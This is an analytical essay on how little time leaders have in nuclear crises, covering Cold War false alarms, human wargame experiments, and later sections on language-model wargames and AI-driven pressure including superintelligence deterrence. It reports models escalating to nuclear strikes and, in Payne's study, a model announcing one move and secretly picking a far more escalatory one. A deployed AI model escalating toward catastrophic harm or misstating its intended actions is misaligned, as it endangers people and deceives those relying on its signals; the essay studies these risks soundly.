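On the morning of 9 November 1979, screens at the North American air defence headquarters in Colorado, the Pentagon and other command posts showed a large Soviet missile attack. Someone had let a training scenario into the live warning system. Fighters took off, as did the aircraft from which the president would command a nuclear war, though he was not on board. Officers contacted the satellite and radar stations directly and learned that none was detecting missiles. The scare lasted about six minutes.

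The attack on the screens looked plausible because its designers had meant it to. Several command posts displayed the same thing, but this did not confirm the attack, because the same computers supplied them all. Officers could ask for the raw sensor data, which settled the matter. Six minutes were enough for this particular check.

Early on 3 June 1980, screens at Strategic Air Command in Nebraska showed incoming submarine-launched missiles, first a couple and then many more. Bomber crews started their engines. But the numbers changed without any pattern, and different command posts saw different attacks. Officers again checked the sensors, found no missiles, and concluded within minutes that the warning was false. The same fault returned three days later. A computer chip worth less than a dollar had been putting random digits into messages that should have reported zero missiles.

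Prior expectations probably influenced how officers judged the warning more in 1980 than in 1979. The officers had been through a false alarm less than seven months earlier, and the pattern on the screens matched no attack anyone had planned for.

Gates later described how a military aide woke Zbigniew Brzezinski, Carter's national security adviser, at three in the morning to report 220 Soviet missiles. Brzezinski asked for confirmation, and the aide called back to say the number was 2,200. By Gates's account, Brzezinski was about a minute from telephoning the president when a third call told him that other warning systems showed nothing. Writers have disagreed about which false alarm this was, though the hour fits the one in June 1980.

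The Soviet false alarm came just after midnight on 26 September 1983. Lieutenant Colonel Stanislav Petrov was on duty at the bunker that received data from the Soviet Union's new warning satellites. The system reported one American missile, then four more, and rated its reliability as high. Petrov told his superiors that the alarm was false. Investigators later found that the satellites had mistaken sunlight reflected from high clouds for the heat of missiles.

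Petrov could not check the warning as the Americans had. Ground radars showed nothing, but real missiles would not yet have been within their range. He relied mainly on what he had learned about a first strike, which was that the Americans would launch hundreds of missiles at once, so five made no sense to him. He also distrusted the system because the military had rushed it into service. He reported a false alarm within a few minutes, but he said years later that he had never been sure, and that more than twenty minutes passed before he knew that no missiles were coming.

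Expectations therefore played a clearer part in settling the 1983 alarm than in settling either American one, but they could also have misled Petrov. Soviet forces had shot down a South Korean airliner three weeks earlier, and relations with Washington were terrible, so another officer might have expected an attack. An American strike meant to kill the Soviet leadership with a handful of missiles would have looked very much like what Petrov saw.

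### Why the same alarm is more dangerous in a crisis

Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating a probability on new evidence, shows how much depends on what people expect. Let p be the chance of an attack on a given day before any alarm, h the chance that the system detects a real attack, and f the chance of a false alarm on a day without one. Then

chance that an alarm is real = (p × h) ÷ (p × h + (1 − p) × f)

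Suppose the system catches 99 per cent of attacks and produces one false alarm a year, so f is 1/365. On a quiet day, when the chance of an attack is perhaps one in 100,000, an alarm has less than a 0.5 per cent chance of being real. In a grave crisis, officials might put the chance of an attack that day at one in twenty, which would make the same alarm 95 per cent likely to be real.

Suppose a second, independent sensor misses one real attack in a hundred and is equally unlikely to show one that isn't there. If it shows nothing, the probability of a real attack falls from 95 per cent to about 16 per cent. Waiting for the radars would delay the decision of the president in the example until three minutes after the briefing ends, a short wait for that much information. The calculation assumes that the sensors fail independently, but the command posts of 1979 failed together.

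None of the three alarms came during a confrontation like that of October 1962, when officials expected war any day. They show that trained officers can recognise a false warning when they already find an attack hard to believe, but they are poor evidence of what those officers would do after a week of expecting an attack. None of the alarms reached a head of government for a decision, so they did not test how a leader would use the minutes left to decide.

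### What people choose when they take the president's place

Sharon Weiner and Moritz Kütt, who study nuclear weapons policy, built a virtual-reality exercise that simulates the decision a president would face after a missile warning. They called it the Nuclear Biscuit, after the card that carries the president's identification codes. A participant in a headset sits in the Oval Office, learns that hundreds of warheads seem to be heading for the United States, and has about fifteen minutes to choose a response. Most of the early participants reportedly ordered a nuclear strike. Because everyone faces the same time limit, the exercise can't show how time pressure affects the choice. That would require a second group with the same scenario and several hours to think.

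The list of options also affects the decision. Paul Slovic, a psychologist who has long studied risk judgment, reports that many people choose not to launch when the list includes "no launch", but most choose some form of retaliation when it doesn't, even if they are deeply uneasy about it. *Charting a Path Beyond Nuclear Weapons*, by Slovic, Rodriguez Nuesch and Vicente, draws on this work but gives no percentages, so it doesn't establish how large the difference is. People can refuse every option on a list, but under pressure they seem to treat the list as complete. This matters for missile warning because the briefing in the timeline lasts only a few minutes and presents options written years earlier.

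Adding a worse option can also change people's choices. *When Our Minds Go Nuclear* (Slovic, Peterson, McDermott and colleagues, 2026) reports a survey of 2,957 American adults about an imaginary ground war with Iran that the United States was going to win. Respondents first chose between continuing the war and dropping a nuclear bomb on an Iranian city to end it. Half were told the bomb would kill 100,000 civilians, and half were told it would kill two million. Later, everyone saw the ground war and both bombs listed together. The researchers expected the smaller strike to gain support when compared with the larger one, and they concluded that people appalled by a nuclear strike may come to support it as a lesser evil.

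The number of American soldiers who would die if the war went on ranged from 100 to 40,000 across groups. Even at 100, support for the bomb that would kill two million was significant. Support fell when the article mentioned political opposition to the war and gave no figure for American deaths. It was also lower when a strike would cut American losses from 20,000 to 12,000 than when it would cut them from 8,000 to zero, although both strikes saved 8,000 soldiers. According to *The Human Biases Behind Nuclear Decisions*, a summary by the Nuclear Threat Initiative, the strike that would kill 100,000 was the most common choice in every condition.

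No missile was heading for the United States in this story, and nobody had to answer within minutes. The survey is evidence that the way an adviser presents a choice can change what people choose, even without time pressure. It is weaker evidence about presidents, who have advisers to argue with and would have to live with the result. But respondents could read the article as slowly as they liked, so more time alone would not have removed the effect.

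Charles and Margaret Hermann came closest to testing missile warning directly. In *Counterattack or Delay*, Hermann, Hermann and Cantor (1974) reanalysed simulation runs in which players learned that a strategic attack was about to hit their state and did not know who had launched it. They could strike back at once or hold their fire. Seven factors seemed to influence the choice:

- whether the state had a system that would let its weapons survive;
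- its economic strength;
- its military strength;
- how much tension the decision-makers saw in the world;
- how ambiguous they found the situation;
- their style of making decisions;
- their self-esteem.

Two of the seven concern what players already believed about the world and the situation, and two more concern what sort of people they were. Ambiguity mattered here, whereas Hermann's earlier experiments had failed to confirm that it made players less likely to act. This may be because players who can't identify an attacker have no obvious target. Hermann and colleagues searched many variables in data they already had, which can turn up a few connections by chance. They drew the modest and probably correct conclusion that safe weapons are only part of what keeps deterrence stable in an extreme crisis.

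### Winsafe II: a force that can wait

John Raser and Wayman Crow of the Western Behavioral Sciences Institute in La Jolla, California, had already studied what happens to a world of states when one of them can safely wait. In *Winsafe II* (1964), they used the INS and gave one state a force that could survive an attack and retaliate later. They called this a "capacity to delay response".

By later accounts of the study, players came to see a state that could delay its retaliation as stronger, but threats and wars did not become rarer, and if anything there were more of them. The state seems to have used its security to press its neighbours harder. Strategists had good reason to expect a calmer world, because a state that can retaliate next week has no need to fire on an uncertain warning today, and its opponents gain little by striking first.

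The number of games is small, and their rules may explain part of the result. The INS gave governments few ways to benefit from being safe. A real state with secure weapons can cut its arms budget, reassure its allies or turn to its domestic affairs, and its leaders remember what war is like. Still, the result goes against what people who worry about missile warning often assume, that a government which feels less hurried will be less dangerous.

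### The case for longer decision time

In *Crisis Stability in Soviet-American Strategic Relations*, written in the late 1980s, Hermann explained why haste and vulnerable weapons are a bad combination. He thought war between the superpowers was far more likely to grow out of a crisis than to begin with a sudden attack in peacetime. Leaders pay closer attention in a crisis, so they may discover that their forces are weaker than they had thought. Each side also raises its readiness as a precaution, which the other may mistake for preparation to attack. If leaders conclude that their forces would not survive a first strike and that war is coming anyway, striking first begins to look sensible. They may also expect their opponents to reason the same way.

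Weapons and command systems that can survive an attack break this chain at the first conclusion. Hermann reported that specialists generally agreed the world would be safer if both superpowers were confident they had such systems. The American government spent heavily on its command and communications in the second half of the 1980s. The 1987 treaty on intermediate-range missiles helped Moscow more directly by removing the American Pershing II missiles in West Germany, which could have destroyed much of the Soviet command system with little or no warning.

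Other proposals would change procedures, not weapons. Slovic and colleagues want "do not launch" and "pause and verify" to appear on the same page as the strike options, in the same format. They also want checklists, independent challenge and steps that deliberately slow the decision. Such delays are hard to reconcile with launch on warning. A five-minute challenge to the president's choice would use nearly half of the twelve minutes in the example, and after a submarine launch there would be no time for one. These reforms make sense mainly for a government that has already decided it can tolerate losing its silos.

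Daniel Post, one of the survey's researchers and a former nuclear strike adviser to the American military, has a narrower proposal. He told NTI that the president should at least have to consult a wide range of advisers when a decision is not urgent, as when the United States is considering using nuclear weapons first. Because this rule wouldn't apply during a missile attack, it wouldn't slow the response to one, but it also wouldn't help with false alarms.

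One objection to these proposals is that they could weaken deterrence, since an enemy who believes that the president will wait might hope to destroy the silos and then threaten the cities. Lower readiness in peacetime also means that governments would have to raise it in a crisis, which is exactly the kind of preparation that Hermann worried about. A force that needs two days to get ready gives leaders two more days in calm times, but in tense times it could start a race to get ready first. Submarines at sea largely avoid both problems because they can wait while staying on alert.

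The objection from boldness is harder to answer, and it has support beyond *Winsafe II*. Glenn Snyder, a political scientist, argued in the 1960s that if neither side can win by striking first with nuclear weapons, each may feel freer to start a smaller war. Suppose secure forces led a government into twice as many crises but made it a tenth as likely to launch on a false alarm in each one. There would be a fifth as many accidental launches, but twice as many chances for an ordinary war to start and get out of hand. Whether that would be better overall depends on how often small wars between nuclear states grow into large ones, and there have been too few such wars to know.

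The case for waiting still looks stronger. An attack already seems more likely during a crisis, so by Bayes' rule a false alarm is most convincing then, and a bolder government would get into more crises. It would therefore have more need of a force that lets it ignore a warning screen for ten minutes. The effects of boldness also develop over weeks, which gives diplomats time to respond.

Some of the useful time comes before any missile is launched. Nancy Gallagher built this into *Nuclear Decisions*, a role-playing game from the Center for International and Security Studies at Maryland (CISSM), which she directs. A player's earlier choices about arms control and contacts with Moscow determine what information is available during an apparent launch and how ambiguous signals look. She has her students play it several times, for example once as a hawk and once as a dove, and compare how they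 reached the end.

Such contacts have to reach the people watching the screens. In January 1995 Norway launched a large research rocket, and Russian radar crews thought it might be an American submarine missile. The alarm went up to President Boris Yeltsin, whose aides brought him the briefcase used to authorise a nuclear launch, though some specialists doubt anyone in Moscow took the threat very seriously. Norway had told Russia about the launch weeks in advance, but nobody had passed the notice to the radar crews.

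## Deadlines in wargames played by people and by language models

Hermann's 1963 experiment varied how long players had to decide, but most later wargames were not experiments. Organisers ran each scenario only once or twice because they wanted to train people or explore a new problem, so nobody could separate the effect of one condition from the quirks of the players.

### Experiments with human teams

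Around 2018, several American researchers began running wargames as experiments again. In *Wargaming as a Methodology* (2021), Schechter, Schneider and Shaffer argued for repeating a game many times under close control, even if that made it somewhat less realistic. Their International Crisis Wargame has a short, abstract scenario, a facilitator who reads from a script, and no opponent. This makes teams easy to compare, but a team cannot escalate step by step against a rival, as governments did in July 1914.

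*Hacking Nuclear Stability* (Schneider, Schechter and Shaffer, 2023) reports what 580 players in 115 teams did in this game. Each team acted as the cabinet of a nuclear-armed state. In the first scenario, a neighbour seizes a border region. In the second, it invades and readies its nuclear forces. The researchers randomly varied whether a team could hack and disable the neighbour's nuclear command system, and whether the neighbour could do the same to the team.

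No team used nuclear weapons in the first scenario, and 9 per cent did in the second. Every team that used them could hack the neighbour. Among teams that could hack and were safe from hacking themselves, 21 per cent used nuclear weapons, which is perhaps half a dozen teams. Teams that feared being hacked mostly held back, but many chose to let lower commanders launch nuclear weapons (pre-delegation) or to automate the launch, even though no one had shortened their time to decide.

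All the teams had the same schedule, about three hours for both scenarios, so the game cannot show the effect of having less time. The briefing gave teams with access to the neighbour's system one reason to use it soon, warning that nobody knew how long the access would last. Of the teams that could hack and were not vulnerable themselves, 45 per cent did so even in the milder first scenario. But every team with access read the same warning, so the results do not show whether they hacked because they felt hurried or because they liked the weapon.

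Erik Lin-Greenberg's experimental wargames also varied technology. He compared how teams responded to an adversary shooting down a drone versus a crewed aircraft. Neither he nor Schneider and colleagues varied how long players had to decide, so Hermann's runs remain better evidence on the effect of decision time.

### Twenty-one games between language models

Language models can play far more wargames than people can. In *Escalation Risks from Language Models in Military and Diplomatic Decision-Making*, Rivera, Schneider and colleagues (2024) had five models play simulated wargames. All five escalated in some form, in ways that were hard to predict, and in rare cases the games ended in the use of nuclear weapons.

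Kenneth Payne, who studies strategy at King's College London, added deadlines to wargames played by language models. *AI Arms and Influence* (Payne, 2026) reports 21 games between three models: GPT-5.2 from OpenAI, Claude Sonnet 4 from Anthropic and Gemini 3 Flash from Google. Each pair played six games, and each model played once against a copy of itself. Nine games were open-ended, and twelve had a deadline of 12, 15 or 20 turns.

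Two models act as the leaders of rival nuclear states, based loosely on the United States and the Soviet Union around 1960. In each turn, a model writes an assessment of the situation and a forecast of its opponent's next move. It then announces a move and picks one, which can differ from the one it announced. Both sides move at the same time. They choose from 30 options, ranging from complete surrender to an all-out nuclear attack. Payne gave each option a number between −95 and 1000, which the models did not see. Moving tactical nuclear weapons forward is 175, a first limited nuclear strike is 450, and a threat to destroy cities is 850.

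The side that picks the higher option gains territory in proportion to the gap between the two choices, and a lead of five points wins the game immediately. If nobody has won by the deadline, the side with more territory wins. A player that is behind near the end therefore has to escalate further than its opponent or lose.

| | Open-ended games | Deadline games |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2, games won | 0 of 4 | 6 of 8 |
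| Claude Sonnet 4, games won | 6 of 6 | 2 of 6 |
| Gemini 3 Flash, games won | 1 of 4 | 3 of 8 |
| GPT-5.2, median of the highest level reached in each game | 175 | 900 |
| GPT-5.2, games with a nuclear strike (450 or above) | 17% | 100% |
| GPT-5.2, average level of all its moves | 78 | 200 |
| Claude Sonnet 4, average level of all its moves | 187 | 198 |
| Gemini 3 Flash, average level of all its moves | 183 | 180 |

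Excluding games in which a model played itself, GPT-5.2's win rate rose from 0 per cent in open-ended games to 75 per cent in games with a deadline, while Claude's fell from 100 to 33 per cent. Claude's fall largely resulted from GPT-5.2's change in play. Claude's average move hardly differed with a deadline, and its escalation typically peaked at around 850 either way. GPT-5.2 lost all three of its open-ended games against Claude and won all three with a deadline, because it began to escalate as much as Claude already did. Of the three models, only GPT-5.2 clearly changed its conduct under a deadline.

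Even that result rests on few games. If deadlines made no difference, all six of GPT-5.2's wins would fall among its eight deadline games by chance about once in 33 times. GPT-5.2 also played Gemini, the weakest player overall, five times with deadlines but only once in the open-ended games. Its games against Claude are a fairer comparison. GPT-5.2 lost the three open-ended games and won the three with deadlines, a split that chance would produce once in 20 times. Payne acknowledges that 21 games cannot support firm statistical conclusions about everything he found.

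GPT-5.2 reached a full nuclear exchange (1000) in two games, both with deadlines and both times by accident. Under the game's accident rule, any move at the nuclear level has a 5 to 15 per cent chance of rising one to three steps on the ladder, and only the side that made the move learns that it was an accident. GPT-5.2 had chosen a final nuclear warning (950) in one game and a campaign of several tactical strikes (725) in the other, which rose by the maximum three steps. Gemini was the only model to choose all-out nuclear war, which it did by the fourth turn of a deadline game.

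The rule does not excuse the choices that came before it, because a leader who orders several nuclear strikes takes a known risk that something will go wrong. GPT-5.2 took that risk far more often in games with a deadline than in games without one.

### A last turn is not a shorter turn

Payne's deadlines left the models with fewer turns but did not reduce their deliberation time on each turn. On the last turn before a deadline, a model wrote the same kinds of assessment and forecast as on the first, and no rule cut it short. The results therefore don't show that models, like hurried people, choose worse when they have less time to think. In one game, GPT-5.2 wrote that time pressure might bias its assessments toward the worst case, but such statements are familiar from human accounts of crises and are poor evidence that the model was hurried.

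What changed is that the game had a known end, which alters the value of restraint. Let g be the gain from escalating now, c the harm that the opponent could do by hitting back later, and s the chance that there will be a later turn. For a player who cares only about the game, escalating pays if

g > s × c

Suppose escalating gains a player 5 points but leads to a loss of 8 if the game continues. If another turn is certain to follow, escalating leaves the player 3 points worse off. On the last turn the loss can't follow, so any gain is worth taking. A deadline can therefore change a player's choice even if the player thinks just as carefully as before.

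GPT-5.2's text follows this reasoning closely. In one game, whoever held more territory on turn 15, the last turn, would get all of the contested mineral deposits. GPT-5.2 was behind on that turn, wrote that there was "no future turn to recover", ordered a limited nuclear strike and won. In another game, Claude was nearly four points ahead on turn 11 of 12 when GPT-5.2 threatened cities and won outright.

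The models in Payne's open-ended games knew that play would stop after 40 turns. Only two games lasted that long. In one of them, Claude announced a move at 175 on turn 40 and then made one at 850, a last-minute jump like those GPT-5.2 made in the shorter games. One game proves little, but it suggests that the 40-turn limit acted as a distant deadline, and that GPT-5.2 was not the only model whose play changed at the end.

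The last turn alone cannot explain the results, because six of the twelve deadline games ended more than two turns before the deadline. A player that expects a desperate move at the end may strike first, and its opponent may expect that too, so a deadline can also affect earlier turns. Or the models may have been responding to something else in those scenarios.

The effect of a deadline depends a great deal on what happens when it passes. Alvin Roth, Keith Murnighan and Françoise Schoumaker found in 1988 that people dividing money in the laboratory reached many of their agreements in the final seconds. Neither side got anything without an agreement, so the approaching deadline gave both a reason to settle. In Payne's game, the side that was ahead at the deadline won, so the approaching deadline gave the side that was behind a reason to attack.

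A test that separates the two effects would use a single scenario with identical wording and vary the ending and the thinking time independently.

| | Full time to think | Less time to think |
|---|---|---|
| No known last turn | Baseline | Effect of less deliberation time |
| Known last turn | Deadline effect | Both together |

In the top row, the game would have a one-in-fifteen chance of stopping after each turn. It would still last fifteen turns on average, but players would never know in advance which turn would be the last. In the example above, s × c would be about 7.5 on every turn, so escalating for a gain of 5 would never be worthwhile. In the right-hand column, human teams would get fewer minutes per move, and language models would have a lower limit on how much they could write before choosing.

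Wargames that give people five minutes and language models a word limit would not measure quite the same thing, since the people would feel hurried and the models presumably would not. In the games with people, it would also help to add a group that is told time is short but gets as much as everyone else, to test Janis and Mann's account of panic.

Such a test is practical with language models. If a condition raised the share of games with nuclear use from 20 to 50 per cent, about 40 games in each cell would usually be enough to detect the increase. Four cells would require 160 games, nearly eight times as many as Payne ran. Human teams that need three hours for a game would take far longer to play them.

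### Deadlines that came with a story

Payne built the deadlines into the scenarios rather than applying them as a separate treatment, so he "cannot fully isolate temporal effects from scenario-specific content". He still thinks the deadlines were responsible, because each model behaved consistently across scenarios.

The wording of the scenarios gives reason to doubt this. The open-ended games concerned a wavering alliance or a rising power challenging a declining one. In one deadline game, the briefing said that the opponent was about to launch a massive nuclear strike and that success required decisive nuclear action. Another briefing told each leader that defeat would mean prison or execution, and that "all options must be considered" despite the nuclear taboo. A model that used nuclear weapons in these games may have been following its instructions, and might have done the same without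 a deadline.

The best evidence for Payne's view comes from some earlier rounds of the scenario about an imminent nuclear strike, in which the game did not enforce the deadline. GPT-5.2 tended to de-escalate in those rounds, although the briefing urged it to strike first. Once the game enforced the deadline, GPT-5.2 escalated. The story was nearly the same in both cases, unlike in the main comparison. But Payne gives no counts for the earlier rounds, so it is hard to say how strong this evidence is.

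Wording can affect models' choices even without a deadline. Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues (2026), in *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark*, tested eight models on 151 written scenarios, 76 of them about escalation in a crisis. Each question stood alone, so no model faced a last turn. Some versions also stated that the state's survival was in danger and mentioned a nuclear strike as a possible response. This added wording made three of the eight models choose a nuclear threat or strike more often. Payne's deadline briefings contained similar language.

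Jensen and colleagues also asked every question five times, with the options in random order, and all five answers agreed on only 43 per cent of the escalation questions. A single game between two models involves dozens of such choices, so it is a very noisy measurement, and Payne had only one to three games for most combinations of scenario and opponent.

### Where the escalation comes from

In *I'm Sorry, Dave. I'm Afraid I Can't De-escalate* (*War on the Rocks*, April 2026), Ankit Panda, who studies nuclear policy at the Carnegie Endowment, and Andrew Reddie, who runs wargames at Berkeley, object to treating games between language models as evidence about human crises. They call this a "category error", because a wargame is a method for studying human judgment, while a game between language models yields data about the models. Payne had said much the same about his own results, so they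 were arguing mostly with the commentary on his study.

They suspect that models escalate because of what they have read. The classic works on nuclear strategy are about threats and resolve, governments exaggerate in public how willing they are to use nuclear weapons, and few people write about how to accept defeat. This could plausibly explain why models generally escalate so much, but not why GPT-5.2 held back in one set of games and not in the other, since its training was the same in both.

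Payne guesses that this difference comes from training with human feedback, which rewards answers that people rate highly. He thinks this training taught GPT-5.2 a restraint that gives way when defeat looks certain. Panda and Reddie say he hypothesized that such training makes models escalate, which is close to the opposite of what he wrote. As Payne concedes, nobody outside OpenAI can check his hypothesis.

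*Where Does AI Escalation Come From?* (League and Dawson, 2026), published in the same magazine in September, reported a result that complicates both accounts. The two analysts, from Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory, had models play two nuclear states with a border dispute. The models set their own aims and wrote their own moves instead of picking from a menu. They found ways out of the crisis, even after the organisers gave one side new tactical nuclear weapons. When the organisers then told that side to settle the dispute on its own terms, the game turned nuclear.

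League and Dawson ran each version only a few times and say they cannot tell whether the goal or the free-form moves made their results differ from Payne's. Still, their finding is relevant to deadlines because Payne's mineral contest combined a deadline with an explicit goal, as the side holding more territory on turn 15 would take everything. If an explicit goal is enough to make models escalate, the goal rather than the deadline might explain some of GPT-5.2's reversal.

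They propose a few hundred games with one fixed version of one model, varying the goal and the format of the moves but not the deadline. Also varying whether the model knows which turn is last would double the number of conditions and directly test Payne's most striking result. That test matters because Payne expected newer versions to replace all three of his models soon.

They also found that in a set of Napoleonic games France invaded Russia in 1812 whatever else had happened, as if the model were repeating the historical record. The Hermanns had worried that students might recognise July 1914 behind its disguise. A model trained on thousands of books about that summer would be much more likely to recognise it, so we would learn little about the effect of ultimatums from replaying 1914 with language models.

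### Models beside human players

Schneider told an interviewer at the Hoover Institution that her published definition of a wargame includes human players. League and Dawson would widen the definition to include any decision-maker, because they expect people and AI systems to make strategic decisions together. The definition matters less than whether anyone has had people and models play the same game.

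Max Lamparth and colleagues, Schneider among them, compared language models with national security experts in a wargame about a crisis between the United States and China. Payne writes that the models were significantly more aggressive than the experts. Jensen and colleagues write more cautiously that the models' responses "can be" more aggressive. Both agree that the models' choices shifted when the scenario changed. The game had no nuclear options, so it cannot show whether experts would have stopped escalating where Payne's models continued.

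Nuclear strikes occurred in 95 per cent of Payne's games, against 9 per cent of human teams in the more severe scenario of the cyber game. Much of this gap could come from the number of choices. A human team decided once per scenario, while Payne's games averaged about 16 turns with two players, or some 31 choices. If every choice carried a 9 per cent chance of a nuclear strike, and the choices were independent, then

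chance of at least one strike = 1 − 0.91³¹ ≈ 95 per cent

The exact match is a coincidence, and real choices in a crisis depend on each other. In the benchmark by Jensen and colleagues, the model most prone to nuclear use chose it in 1.9 per cent of its answers. By the same formula, that rate would produce a strike in about 45 per cent of games. A longer crisis gives people more time to think but also more chances to go wrong, so a comparison that ignores length will make whoever plays the longer game look more reckless.

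Concessions are a better sign of a real difference between people and models. Across the 21 games, no model chose any of the eight options that gave something up, whether or not a deadline was near. Human leaders sometimes do concede, as Russia did over Bosnia in 1909 and Khrushchev did over Cuba in 1962, both with little time to answer. Payne's scoring may partly explain the difference, since it counted territory and gave a losing side nothing for avoiding a war, whereas Khrushchev could withdraw his missiles and still have a country to govern.

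## How AI could shorten the time to decide

A president has only minutes to respond to a missile warning because warheads fly fast and silos cannot move. AI changes neither fact, but it could rush governments in other ways. Automated weapons and hacking tools could act before officials have met. AI advisers that answer in seconds could tempt each side to decide as fast as the other. A government that expects a rival to gain a decisive lead through AI could also conclude it must act by a certain date.

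### Machines that act between meetings

*Deterrence in the Age of Thinking Machines* (RAND, 2020) describes a wargame in which China was the dominant power in its region, the United States, Japan and South Korea were trying to balance against it, and all sides had AI and autonomous weapons. Players chose how much freedom to give their machines and used those settings to signal resolve. Lead author Yuna Huh Wong said in a RAND interview, *The Serious Side of Gaming* (2020), that her team had wondered whether only robots would destroy each other and nobody would care. Instead, people died in the game and tension rose sharply.

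The speed of the autonomous systems led to escalation that nobody intended. A player who lets a weapon fire without asking has made the decision in advance, before knowing what the target will be. This is an extreme form of Hermann's reflexive situation. The officials who started the Berlin airlift could adjust their plan as they went, but nobody can adjust an order that a machine has already carried out. RAND also expected machines to be worse than people at understanding signals, especially those meant to calm things down. Kennedy sent such a signal when he let the tanker Bucharest through the blockade in 1962, and a system with orders to stop every tanker would have stopped the ship.

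RAND called the study exploratory, and it drew on a single game. Without a matching game between crewed forces, it is hard to tell how much of the escalation came from automation rather than the scenario.

*Algorithmic Stability*, from the Washington research institute CSIS, describes the worry that fast autonomous weapons and unreliable AI recommendations could set off what some writers call a "flash war". The name recalls the "flash crash" of 6 May 2010, when American share prices plunged and mostly recovered within about half an hour as automated traders sold to one another. Prices steadied after an exchange's safeguard halted trading in an important futures contract for five seconds, but there is no equivalent body that can halt two hostile states.

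Hacking is probably the area where AI is closest to acting at machine speed in practice. By 2026, evaluators were finding that AI systems could complete longer and longer hacking tasks without help, and agents had broken into the computers of real organisations during tests. Evaluators usually rate these tasks by how long they would take a skilled person, so the results measure how much work a machine can do before anyone has to step in, not how quickly two states' machines would respond to each other.

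There is only a rough guess at the pace of such an exchange. *AI as Strategist*, a study in which a few AI models proposed strategies, foresees AI agents trading dozens of moves a day while human leaders risk becoming "helpless observers". It describes its evidence as anecdotal. At 48 moves a day, machines would have made more than 200 moves between President Truman's first meeting on Korea and his decision to send ground forces.

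Two hundred moves do not necessarily shorten the time leaders have to decide, because after 200 probes of a computer network they may still face the same decision. If hackers black out a city, engineers can usually restore the power, and the government can take a week to work out who was responsible. Missile warning is a much better comparison for moves that nobody can undo, such as sinking a warship with its crew, or for attacks that disable the forces a government would need to respond.

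### Advice at the rival's pace

Few governments would let a machine decide to launch nuclear weapons, so AI seems more likely to affect a nuclear crisis through warnings and recommendations. In *Play to prevent*, a commentary for the European Leadership Network, a security think tank, Rautenbach (2025) expects the final decision to remain mostly with humans. He is more concerned about tools that influence how people see a problem and which options they consider. He thinks they could shorten the time to decide and strengthen existing biases towards aggression.

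Lavender, an AI system, generated lists of targets for Israeli forces in Gaza. Israeli intelligence previously went through a lengthy process to approve a target. Six unnamed intelligence officers said that with Lavender, a person might spend as little as 20 seconds on each target, checking only that the target was male. Their account remains largely unverified. At 20 seconds each, one person could approve 180 targets an hour, compared with six if each took ten minutes. The officers attributed the haste to the army's own procedure. A tool can therefore reduce the time people spend deliberating even when the time they have to decide stays the same.

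Competition could make such haste hard to avoid. Suppose two governments each need 24 hours to answer the other's moves. One adopts AI advisers and answers in six hours, so the situation changes before the other's staff have finished their work. The other then adopts AI advisers too. Now both answer in six hours, so neither has an advantage, and each has 18 fewer hours in which an official with doubts might catch a mistake. Neither can safely go back to 24 hours unless the other does too.

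The argument that AI could shorten the time to decide assumes that a late answer does harm. Horowitz (2026), writing in the *Texas National Security Review*, argues that the effect of AI on strategic stability will depend fundamentally on second-strike capabilities, the forces that can still retaliate after an attack. A government with missile submarines at sea does not have to decide as fast as a rival that uses AI. Horowitz also thinks that, as people gain experience with AI, they may become less prone to automation bias, the habit of accepting a machine's answer too readily.

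A workshop that the European Leadership Network reported on in February 2026 suggests that people do not simply obey AI advice. *Towards a better understanding of human bias in nuclear decision-making* (Pogrebna and Paul, 2026) describes a simulated nuclear crisis in which participants, including military advisers, behavioural scientists and technology developers, worked with uncertain information and AI-assisted inputs. They embraced the AI's output when it fitted their views and dismissed it when it did not. The output sometimes encouraged them to be certain too soon and sometimes exposed hidden assumptions.

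The organisers designed the workshop to provoke reflection, not to measure an effect, so it cannot show how common this behaviour is. If officials behave this way, an AI system that agrees with frightened officials will end their discussion early, and one that disagrees will have little influence. Similarly, a false missile warning is most convincing to people who already expect an attack.

### The closing window

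A government could also feel rushed when it has months to decide. In *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang argued that states will not stand by while a rival builds superintelligence, meaning AI that far exceeds people at nearly all mental tasks. Hendrycks and Khoja restate the argument in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option* (2025). If only one state had superintelligence, it might develop weapons that undermine nuclear deterrence. Its rivals could not trust a promise to use superintelligence peacefully, so they would threaten to sabotage the project with anything from cyberattacks to missile strikes on data centres. The threat is credible because large data centres are hard to hide underground. If every state expects sabotage, none should try to gain dominance.

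Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang called this Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), after the mutual assured destruction of the Cold War. Nuclear retaliation can come after the enemy has acted, but sabotage has to come before the rival succeeds, so a state that relies on MAIM for deterrence has a deadline for acting.

The main danger point is "intelligence recursion", when AI systems design their successors without human researchers. The time left to decide on sabotage depends on how fast that process runs and on the recognition lag, the time between the start of a harmful event and the moment those responsible know of it:

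time to choose = time from the start of recursion to a decisive lead − recognition lag − time to carry out sabotage

David Abecassis, a critic of MAIM, argues that recursion could take only days to weeks. Hendrycks and Khoja reply that most projections say it would take months to years. The table uses invented figures, a recognition lag of four weeks and two weeks to carry out the sabotage, to show how much this disagreement matters.

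| Time from recursion to a decisive lead | Weeks left to choose |
|---|---|
| 3 weeks | −3 |
| 26 weeks | 20 |
| 104 weeks | 98 |

If Abecassis is right, a rival could not respond after recursion had begun, just as a president could not save the silos from a nearby submarine's missiles without skipping a step. A frightened government would have to act before then, on a guess. With 20 weeks, it would have more time than Europe had in the summer of 1914, but its leaders might still believe, as Conrad did, that every delay made their position worse.

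*The Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, by Burdette and Demelash, examines when such fears might lead to war. According to the newsletter Import AI, which quotes the research, they found the danger highest if leaders believe that advanced AI will bring explosive growth and decisive military advantages, especially if they also expect rapid change and a lasting benefit from being first. These are beliefs about the future, so leaders could feel a deadline even if none existed.

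### Whether anyone could see the date coming

Jason Ross Arnold doubts that governments could observe a rival's progress well enough for MAIM to work. In AI Frontiers' *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025), he notes that spies can watch chips, data centres and computing power, but a breakthrough may come from a new algorithm. In January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek released R1, which had cost much less to develop than leading American models. Officials from both the Biden and Trump administrations said it had surprised them.

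Governments could misjudge a rival's progress in AI. Washington might see China stockpiling chips for a national cloud computing service and mistake this for a bid for superintelligence, or it might miss a powerful new design. Arnold also describes a spiral similar to the one Schelling feared, in which each side attacks because it expects to be attacked as soon as it looks close to success. Modern War Institute's *An Algorithmic Loosening of the Atomic Screw* likewise questions the common assumption that great powers could identify the critical threshold before superintelligence arrives.

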